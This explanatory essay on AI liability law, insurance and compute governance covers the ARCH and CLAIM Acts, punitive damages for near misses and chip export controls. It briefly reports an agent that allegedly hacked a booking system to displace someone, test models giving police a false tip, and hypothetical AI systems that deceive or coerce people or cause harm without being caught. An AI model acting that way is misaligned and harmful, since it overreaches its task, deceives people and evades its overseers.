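The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is the full text of the July 2026 model bill whose main terms appear above. It has no legal force unless a state enacts it. The bill declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, so courts would not have to apply the Restatement factors to decide whether it is one.

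The bill puts the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in square brackets so that each state can choose its own figure. The threshold applies to the company, although the Future of Life Institute's summary presents it as a property of the model. A frontier developer is anyone who has carried out or directed a training run above the threshold and who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. A frontier model need only work across at least two cognitive domains and be capable of causing catastrophic harm. A company would therefore be liable for a dangerous model, however small, if it had ever carried out or directed a training run above the threshold, but not otherwise.

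The harm must also reach one of the thresholds given earlier: 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have been too small. An accident that killed 99 people, badly injured 400 and destroyed $900 million of property could also fall outside the ARCH Act, and its victims would then have to prove negligence or a defect. But the act counts deaths across all of a developer's models over twelve months, so one more death in an unrelated incident could bring the first 99 within it. These thresholds fit poorly with Shavell's model, in which the developer should count every unit of expected harm. The act adds nothing to a developer's liability for an accident just below the thresholds, and a great deal to its liability for a slightly larger one.

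The bill's drafting may let some plaintiffs avoid the harm threshold. The institute's summary describes frontier development as ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm", but the declaration in the bill has no such limit, and another section preserves every existing common-law claim. Someone with a smaller injury could therefore bring a common-law claim and argue that the legislature has already classed frontier development as abnormally dangerous. A court might well reject this argument because it would make the harm thresholds almost pointless, but a state that adopted the text would do better to close the gap.

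Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. They would not have to work out which developer was most to blame, because liability would be joint and several, meaning that each frontier developer that contributed to the model would owe the whole amount. Suppose one frontier developer trained a base model, another enhanced it, and the enhanced model caused $2 billion of damage. The victims could collect all $2 billion from the first developer, which could then recover the second developer's share. If the second developer had no money, the first would bear the loss.

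The exemption for businesses that only use a model also covers cloud providers, universities and ordinary users, though other laws still apply to all of them. Contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability would be void. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* raises the concern behind these exemptions, which is whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should carry the risk of failures they could not have foreseen. The drawback is that if a small firm strips out a model's safeguards, the company that trained the model pays for the resulting harm under the act, because the small firm isn't a frontier developer.

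Strict liability matters most for developers that publish their model's weights. Such a developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm from any deployment of the model, or of any model derived from it, within five years of release. The harm must be "reasonably foreseeable", so the parties would still argue partly about what the developer ought to have known. This condition does not apply to models the developer keeps on its own servers. The general rule in the same section covers "all catastrophic harm" from a frontier model and makes no exception for open ones, so a plaintiff whose harm was unforeseeable or came more than five years after release might try to rely on that rule instead.

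Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it in a rented cloud and harms another company. Under the ARCH Act, the open model's developer would pay if the harm were a catastrophe. Before publishing weights, that developer would have to estimate five years of misuse by people it cannot watch or cut off. Some developers would probably keep their most capable models on their own servers, which may be what the drafters want.

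### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposes a different approach in the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The proposal is a discussion draft, which a member of Congress circulates for comment before introducing a bill. Targeted News Service carried her news release about it on 7 October 2026.

The draft concerns harm by AI agents. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. These third parties bear the externality. According to Stanciuc, the developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. In the worked example, it would therefore have to count the remaining 30. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, by contrast, a developer that had put reasonable limits on its model's hacking skills could ignore that 30.

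Because the CLAIM Act focuses on agents, it could cover much smaller cases than the ARCH Act. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The person who lost the place had no dealings with the developer and would struggle to show what it did wrong. If Trahan's final text sets no minimum level of harm, the cost of many such incidents could affect a developer's daily decisions more than the remote prospect of 100 deaths.

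The Trump administration has come close to this principle without proposing a law. Eastland reports that on 9 October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". Stanciuc notes that Anthropic had just revealed that models it was testing gave police a false tip. Taken literally, the task force's demand applies regardless of fault. But it was made in a press statement, which gives victims no right to sue, and the task force did not say what would happen to companies that refused.

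### Should liability come first?

Weil wants strict liability to be the main tool of AI governance, with regulation filling the gaps. His article replies to van der Merwe and colleagues, who would give regulation the main role and liability a secondary one.

Weil argues that liability suits AI better than a tax on risk, which economists recommend for carbon dioxide. A tax suits carbon dioxide because each tonne adds a roughly known amount to climate risk, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne. With AI, he thinks nobody can say how much risk a given training decision adds, but when a system does serious harm, people will more often be able to trace the harm to its source.

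Van der Merwe and colleagues are less confident about tracing harm. They say that many companies can stand between a developer and a victim, and that harms such as election interference do not cause an injury anyone can sue over. They add that lawsuits can take years or decades and that most settle before a court makes any new law. In response to the delay, Weil asks legislatures to enact strict liability in advance. He argues that developers respond to the expectation of paying damages, so the rule can work before any court has awarded them. He concedes that harms such as election interference would not give anyone grounds to sue.

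Both sides see overconfident developers as a problem, because liability works through a company's own estimate of its risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies that press ahead will be the ones that wrongly believe their models are safe. In the worked example, a developer that puts the remaining harm at 5 when it is 30 expects a total cost of 15 and releases the model. Strict liability will eventually punish this mistake but will not prevent it. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, which would give a more cautious company, the insurer, a say in the decision. Insurance and punitive damages are also central to their dispute over damage too large for a developer to pay for.

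Liability can also discourage developers from looking for risks. A company that fears a negligence suit may prefer not to study a danger, since its own records could show that it knew. In 2024 van der Merwe and two colleagues suggested strict liability for certain risks as one possible remedy, because victims would no longer need those records to prove fault. Ramakrishnan, one of those colleagues, has since argued in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that no change to the liability rules can adequately solve the problem, and calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse". Even under strict liability, a company would still have a reason not to study dangers, because its records can help a victim prove that its model caused the harm. That is a good reason to have outsiders examine models whatever the liability rule.

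Ramakrishnan would build on negligence law instead. If a model behaved much as a human criminal would, or plainly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, courts should let a jury decide the case without requiring further evidence of carelessness. He would also allow claims for financial or emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Together, these changes would considerably help a plaintiff like Hugging Face. Courts already reason similarly about machines. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone.

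Another argument for negligence, made in a Lawfare essay, is that it puts the responsible individuals under scrutiny, whereas strict liability avoids any examination of how people build AI. A negligence trial over a catastrophe would bring out who knew what and who overruled whom. But the Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove what is hidden inside a developer's laboratory, and if they lose for that reason, the scrutiny has done them little good.

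### When the benefits go to other people

In the worked example, strict liability rightly stopped the release because the developer received all of its value. Suppose instead that the same release is worth 35 to the developer and another 15 to other people, for instance by making medical research cheaper. Society now gains 50 at a cost of 40, but the developer still compares 35 with 40 and withholds the model, which it would release under negligence.

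The main economic objection to strict liability for AI is that it makes developers pay for harming strangers without paying them for benefiting them. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider over-deterrence a greater danger under strict liability than under negligence, and Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits to others.

Weil replies that if a model benefits other people, the government should subsidise those benefits. Congress already spends billions of dollars on AI subsidies. In the example, a grant of 15 would make the release profitable again and still leave the developer a reason to reduce the harm. Exempting the developer from damages would also get the model released, but it would reward risky and safe projects alike. He adds that developers may find cheap ways to cut risk once they have to pay for it, such as the research costing 8, and that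 regulation achieving the same reduction in risk would slow innovation at least as much.

The economic argument is persuasive, but it depends on a government that can measure the benefits. Weil doubts that regulators know enough about frontier AI to set good safety rules. The officials awarding grants might not know more, and a legislature could easily pass the liability without the subsidy. Negligence has an information problem too, since a negligence rule would allow the release whether the benefit to other people was 15 or nothing.

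The ARCH Act's harm threshold would soften the objection, but only crudely. If half of the remaining 30 came from accidents below the threshold, a careful developer would face a total cost of 25 and release the model. But it would also release the model if nobody else gained anything, and society would then lose 5.

Strict liability is most likely to deter developers too much when they are deciding whether to release open weights. A company that gives a model away receives little of what others gain from it, but under the ARCH Act it would have to pay, for five years, for foreseeable catastrophes that strangers cause with the model. Researchers and small firms that depend on free models would lose most if developers stopped publishing them. But an open release can't be undone if it turns out to be a mistake, so it is also the decision where society most wants a developer to think about harm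 in advance.

Weil himself doubts that liability would cover all the damage open weights could cause. If terrorists used a modified version of Meta's Llama 4 to build a biological weapon, he thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But no court would make Meta pay if Chinese laboratories learned from the published model and started to catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing out a model that hurt people. Weil accepts that direct regulation of open releases may be needed.

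## What happens when the damage is more than the developer can pay?

In the worked examples above, the developer could pay for any harm it caused, but in the worst accidents it couldn't. A company that cannot pay the full damages it owes is called judgment-proof, and the threat of liability has much less effect on what such a company does before an accident.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that an AI system might help someone deploy a worse virus. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is considering a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $16 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $16 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay at most $0.5 billion, about 3 percent of the harm.

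*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause will take too little care and take on too many risky projects. Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would halve the chance of catastrophe. It would save society $8 billion in expected harm but the company only $0.25 billion, so the company wouldn't pay for it.

Negligence does somewhat better than strict liability here. If the safeguard cost only $0.4 billion, the company would still refuse it under strict liability, because it would save only $0.25 billion. Under negligence, the company would pay for the safeguard if courts treated it as reasonable care, because it would then save the full $0.5 billion. This counts against strict liability, although negligence has this advantage only for safeguards that a court would recognise.

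The $500 billion figure is also generous, because a company's market value depends on what investors expect it to earn, and much of that value would vanish after a disaster. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the assets of AI start-ups are mostly intangible or consist of skilled staff, who can leave.

After some catastrophes, nobody could collect damages. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil gives the examples of human extinction and a disaster so disruptive that the courts stop working. A strict liability statute does not directly affect a developer's incentive to avoid these outcomes.

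Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, doubts that developers' inability to pay damages is the main problem. He considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it and that several start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to pay by raising more money. He puts more weight on the race for market share, how easily rivals can copy safety research, and overconfident founders. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

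He is probably right about $20 billion, and the largest developers have grown since. But his argument doesn't apply to $16 trillion, which no company could pay. The distortions he lists would also increase the shortfall in the example, since a founder who underestimates the risk will count less than 3 percent of the harm.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophes that haven't happened. Courts would award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, when a model does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

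Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each of the hundred would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

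If a near miss is not certain to happen, the award has to be larger than the expected harm. Suppose the release in the first example has a 10 percent chance of causing an incident that the developer can pay for. To make the company expect a bill of $16 billion, the court must award $16 billion divided by 0.1, or $160 billion. The award would be $155 billion if the court subtracted the $0.5 billion the company already expects to lose in the catastrophe. The clinical trial award is not scaled up this way, so it would give the right incentive only if the incident had been certain to happen.

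Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

Here *S* is one plaintiff's punitive award and *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. If there was a 10 percent chance of a $10 million incident, *CT* is $1 million. The awards to all the plaintiffs then add up to ten times *N* if the incident happens, so the developer's expected payment is *N*, as it should be. But the same article suggests that a jury could estimate *CT* from the harm the system has actually done. *CT* would then be $10 million, and the developer would expect to pay only a tenth of *N*. Any statute based on the formula would have to specify whether *CT* means expected or actual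 harm.

The last part of the formula concentrates the punitive damages on the incidents most closely related to a catastrophe. *EP* measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's type of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the risk of that injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average *EP* across all compensable harm. Suppose half of a developer's expected compensable harm comes from models that deceive people, with an *EP* of 1, and half from mistaken medical advice, with an *EP* of 0.2. The deception cases would account for five-sixths of the punitive damages, so the developer would have most reason to prevent deception.

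Juries would find it very hard to estimate *N*. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause each type of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so, then adding up the results. The jury would have to judge the risk as it reasonably appeared at the time of training or release. He says in the AXRP interview that juries need not be accurate as long as they don't err systematically in one direction, and that regulators need a similar estimate before they can write sensible rules. This is a reasonable reply if experts roughly agree. But if one expert puts the risk at one in a million and another at one in a hundred, the award will mostly depend on which of them the jury believes.

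US law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which are harder to prove than negligence. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, but they can't override the due process clause of the federal Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the clinical trial example is 200 times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and a near-miss award is based almost entirely on the risk to such people.

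An earlier ruling, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), supports Weil's argument. The Court upheld a $10 million award in a case with $19,000 of actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. Weil thinks a statute that gave developers clear notice might satisfy the Court's concern about fairness. He does not expect judges to make the change on their own.

Developers might also prevent the small incidents while doing nothing about the large risk, which Weil says worries him too. His formula offers some protection, because the award rises as near misses become rarer. If the company in the example halved the chance of an incident to 5 percent without reducing the catastrophic risk, the award would double to $320 billion and the company would still expect to pay $16 billion.

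That protection fails once the award is more than the company can pay, which in this example means once the chance of an incident falls below about 3 percent. At 1 percent, the court should award $1.6 trillion, but the company could pay only $500 billion, so its expected bill drops from $16 billion to $5 billion. The company could therefore avoid more than two-thirds of the charge by making near misses that rare.

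A related problem is that some catastrophes may come without near misses. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worries about a model capable enough to do serious harm without anyone catching it first. Weil replies that some systems will try to do harm and fail, or will pursue a narrow goal without caring whether they are caught. He says developers only need to expect such incidents for liability to influence them, even if none occurs. But he concedes, both in the interview and in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that if developers can be confident a danger will give no warning, other policies will have to deal with it.

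### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurance would make a developer pay something before any accident, but the developer won't voluntarily buy enough. In the example, an insurer that could cover the full $16 trillion would have to charge at least $16 billion. The developer would have little reason to buy that policy, because $15.5 billion of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell makes this argument about anyone whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause.

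The law could instead require a developer to hold a minimum amount of assets. But that would exclude smaller companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. Compulsory insurance would let them operate if they could pay the premium.

The usual precedent is nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of an American plant must buy private insurance, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors must contribute, even if the accident was at someone else's plant. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum contribution at about $158 million per reactor and counts 95 reactors, which gives about $15 billion. The site's own insurance brings the total to $15.5 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives a total of more than $16 billion,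 which roughly matches this sum once the 5 percent surcharge that the act allows is added.

The act also caps the industry's liability at this total, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further damage. The cap helped persuade private companies to invest in nuclear power. The whole pool would cover a thousandth of a $16 trillion catastrophe.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar arrangement for frontier developers, covering events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Liability would be strict. It would also be exclusive, meaning victims could claim only against the developer and not the businesses using its model. Insurers would then not have to reserve money for several policies covering the same accident, so they could offer more cover on the developer's policy. Liability would also be limited, because Trout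 thinks an unlimited policy would be unaffordable.

Compulsory insurance would also help with overconfident developers, because they can't ignore a premium that is due now the way they may ignore an uncertain future bill.

Trout's other hope is that insurers would supervise developers, as they do in the nuclear industry. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the compulsory liability cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums to what it finds. A separate mutual insurer, owned by its customers, requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry regulates itself. Once, when a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored warnings, the institute shared the warnings with the company's board and the government regulator, which led to both executives being dismissed.

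Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because it caps the operator's liability. He argues that the cap exposes the public to little risk from nuclear plants because regulators know how to make them safe. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so he wants developers to bear the whole risk themselves or through private insurance. Trout responds that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap set well above those assets and backed by insurance would make developers pay more than they would now.

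This answer depends on the level of the cap. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers less active without making them more careful. But for the company worth $500 billion, a $200 billion cap would lower the most it could pay from $500 billion to $200 billion, and its expected bill from $0.5 billion to $0.2 billion. To meet his own condition, Trout would need a much higher cap for the largest developers, and insurers could cover only a small part of it.

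Trout expects governments to cover what the developer can't pay. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether taxpayers should underwrite private AI companies as they underwrite vaccines or nuclear energy, since AI less clearly provides a public good. Tran adds that a catastrophe could injure people in many countries, whose courts and insurance markets differ widely.

Weil's version of compulsory insurance has no cap. As he describes it in the AXRP interview, a regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and set the required cover to match. The developer could release the system if it found an insurer that would sell it an affordable policy. The regulator would have a narrower job than deciding whether a model is safe. But no insurer could offer enough cover for the most dangerous models, so the requirement would amount to a ban on them unless the regulator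 accepted less cover.

The ARCH Act does not require insurance. A developer could owe its victims trillions of dollars under the act, but they would receive only what a bankruptcy court could recover.

### What insurers do now

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of the cover businesses have for AI accidents comes from policies that don't mention AI, mainly cyber, professional and general liability policies, and that insurers have not priced it. Some underwriters may also be too confident in how their customers manage AI risk. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed it adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

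Insurers have started to add exclusions. One reason for their caution is that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a single defect could produce many claims at once. Insurers find that far harder to absorb than many unrelated accidents.

Catastrophes are mostly uninsured already. Trout (2025) writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. From his conversations with insurers, he thinks a few might offer a developer hundreds of millions of dollars of catastrophe cover, at a premium of 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for a typical cyber policy. He expects the market to fail if a developer needs much more than $500 million in cover.

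The biggest technology companies can also insure themselves. Many large corporations own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout expects companies like Google and Microsoft to use their captives to satisfy any insurance requirement that allows it. A captive can set money aside, but it is a poor check on its parent because the parent controls it.

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if they shared incident data and agreed on standards. The lead author's employer would benefit from such a market, although his co-authors include people from universities, insurers and AI developers. The paper does not expect ordinary insurance to cover society-wide disasters, and suggests a mutual insurer owned by the developers, government support, or catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster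 happens.

### When insurance reduces risk

An insured company has less reason to prevent accidents because it has less to lose from them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Shavell found that compulsory insurance leads a company to take the right amount of care if the insurer can observe how careful it is and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care, and requiring insurance makes accidents more likely. The company would still do fewer risky activities, though, because it would pay a premium for each one.

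Trout's 2025 article finds that insurers are most likely to reduce more risk than they create when they cover rare, catastrophic harm to outsiders, which companies have least reason of their own to prevent. In the studies he reviews, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, tended to reduce the risk. Insurers also do more to reduce risk when they have a few very large customers, specialise in one industry, and face little competition. When competition is stronger, a rival can copy an insurer's safety advice or win its newly safer customer with a lower price.

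Under negligence, an insurer covering the whole industry would have some reason to keep standards low, because courts look at industry practice and a higher standard would expose more of its customers to lawsuits. Under strict liability, the insurer would save money only by preventing accidents or making them less severe.

Given these conditions, Trout prefers a narrow insurance requirement to a broad one. If many AI companies each had to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, he expects that insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and do little to improve safety. He would instead require only the leading developers to insure, for at least $2 billion each, against specified catastrophes that the policy could not exclude, and they could not use captives (insurers they own) to meet the requirement. Because he expects few insurers to sell such a policy, he argues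 that governments should encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to make insurers provide joint cover if they refuse.

Trout thinks insurers might charge more than 10 percent of a policy's limit. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost over $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford. The policy would cover almost none of a $16 trillion catastrophe, so its main value would be that an outside insurer with its own money at stake had to inspect the developer.

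Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout cites, argue from experience with cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one. Trout replies that insurers can still require particular safeguards, as cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, and can charge more to companies operating at larger scale. Charging by scale would discourage hasty releases, but by Shavell's reasoning it would not reward a developer for being careful. Requiring safeguards would help only if the insurer knew which ones worked, and for frontier models that is often unknown.

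### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would together cover the rest. American states already use a similar arrangement for insurance companies. When one fails, the surviving insurers help pay its claims.

If developers had to help pay for each other's accidents, victims would receive more money, and each developer would have a reason to watch the others. Companies might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models. A company that develops such a tool now gains little by giving it to a competitor, but it would gain if the tool prevented an accident it would otherwise have to help pay for. Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, so Friedman suggests that the statute include an exemption.

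In the running example, suppose the other developers could pay $4.5 trillion between them. The industry would then expect to pay $5 billion of the $16 billion in harm, or 31 percent, compared with 3 percent if only the developer making the release were liable. That developer would still expect to pay only $0.5 billion, so any extra caution would have to come from pressure by its rivals.

The obvious objection is moral hazard: a company might take more risks if others will help pay. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the company that caused the harm pay everything it can before the others contribute. It would then be no better off than it is now, since victims already bear whatever it can't pay. He has some doubts about bankrupting a developer that might be close to an important safety discovery, or whose staff and technology might go to a less careful company. Rivals could instead lend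 the developer the money and recover it over time.

Friedman would base each company's share on how risky it is, estimated from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These figures mostly measure size, so a developer that spent heavily on safeguards would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. To reward safer companies, as Friedman says it would, the formula would also need to include some measure of safety.

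It's also unclear how much rivals could do. Developers compete for the same customers and guard their research closely, so they would be reluctant to show rivals a model before release. Rivals would also have no power to stop the release unless an agreement or a statute gave them one. Friedman points out that if courts rarely hold developers liable, their rivals have little reason to worry about sharing the bill.

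## Why are chips and data centres a point of control, and who holds it?

No developer could pay the full cost of the worst accidents, and insurers and rival developers could cover only a small part of the remainder. A government that wants to prevent such accidents therefore needs a way to control developers before harm occurs. Compute is an obvious candidate, because training a frontier model requires an enormous number of physical chips, and only a few companies can supply them.

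### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry and 18 co-authors, sets out the standard case. It argues that compute is easier to govern than the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Published ideas are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

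Compute can be measured because chips have known speeds and an inspector can count them. Suppose a data centre holds 100,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40 percent of that in practice. It would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the ARCH Act. A site with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months. Someone who knows how many chips a company has can therefore put a rough limit on what it could have trained.

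Detectability is the weakest of the four. A large data centre can cover several football fields and needs a lot of power and cooling, so satellites can usually find it. But an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite images also can't show which model is being trained inside, or whether the building is used for AI at all, so finding that out requires information from the owner.

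### From lithography machines to developers

The supply chain starts with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses them to make chips that Nvidia, Google and others design. It then combines each chip with high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that other companies supply. Cloud companies buy most of the finished chips, which they use themselves or rent out. The table draws on Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) and its ownership data.

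| Stage | Main companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Manufacture of leading AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most |
| Chip design | Nvidia | Over 66 percent of computing capacity in use, late 2025 |
| Ownership of chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71 percent of computing capacity, end of 2025 |
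| Use of chips | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta | Probably under half of computing capacity, end of 2025 |

Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five cloud and internet companies in the table held 63 percent of the world's total at the start of 2024. Chip design may be becoming less concentrated, because shipments of Google's own chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. All these figures are estimates, since chip companies don't consistently disclose their sales.

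New competitors can't easily enter the early stages of chip production. ASML's lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a company that loses access to ASML or TSMC has no comparable supplier. That gives the Dutch, Taiwanese and American governments a lot of power over who can build AI chips. The United States has the most, because it claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. It used this power to restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, and Huawei now relies on a separate manufacturing chain that produced about 6 percent of the world's AI chips in 2025.

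The situation is different for a government that wants to restrain American developers, because not all of them depend on outside cloud companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A cloud company could in principle cut either of them off. But Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models, so there is no independent company between TSMC and the finished model that could do the same to Google.

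Watching the leading developers would also leave much computing power unobserved. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Most of the remainder is probably used for ordinary commercial work, but a government worried about an unknown developer would have to look there too.

### Seeing who trains what

The simplest way for a government to see who is training large models is to have developers report planned training runs above a certain size. The government can then ask about safety. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required such reports for runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Developers' current reporting duties come mainly from state and European law.

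A developer could fail to report, so the second tool is a check by the cloud company. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which the developer would notify its government or an international body before training, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before giving access to the chips. Checks on cloud customers are called "know your customer", after the identity checks banks use to prevent money laundering.

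The cloud company could estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's data, because it already knows how many chips the customer has rented and for how long. It would need to know who really owns the customer, since the customer could be a shell company. Somebody would also have to combine records from different cloud companies. Otherwise a developer could split its training between two companies, and neither would see a run large enough to report.

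In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't enforce its existing chip controls, or learn how companies get round them, without a scheme like this.

The gap matters because renting a chip can be as useful as owning it. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. No restricted chip had to enter China. As of April 2026, US export rules generally allowed Chinese customers to use chips outside China, subject to sanctions checks and limits on what the chips were used for.

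### Steering who gets chips

Export controls are the only form of compute governance that governments have used on a large scale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip, the H20, that complied with them.

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule on "AI diffusion" that sorted all countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries would get a national allowance of roughly 50,000 H100s over three years, although companies that met security requirements could go beyond it. The rule would have made the US government a gatekeeper for nearly every large data centre abroad. In May 2025,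 two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

Policy on China then changed several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require licences for the H20, after China had imported almost $18 billion worth. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 the US government said it would allow sales of the H200, a considerably better chip. People who favour such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* cites an estimate that the United States would have 21 to 49 times China's AI computing capacity if it exported no chips there.

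Congress is now trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, require businesses to track their chips, and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. A former White House official told them that the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. The licence requirement would address the flight to Malaysia.

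Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which Washington still allows into China case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The measures to ban Blackwell sales to China gained support after lawmakers examined links between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under scrutiny over missing chips. Huang denied to Congress that he had shared sensitive information. The House had not yet voted when the text came out, but one policy scholar expected that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending (Marketplace, 2026, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*).

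All of these measures target China. They don't limit what an American developer can train in the United States, although the government used export powers against American companies' released models in June 2026.

### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

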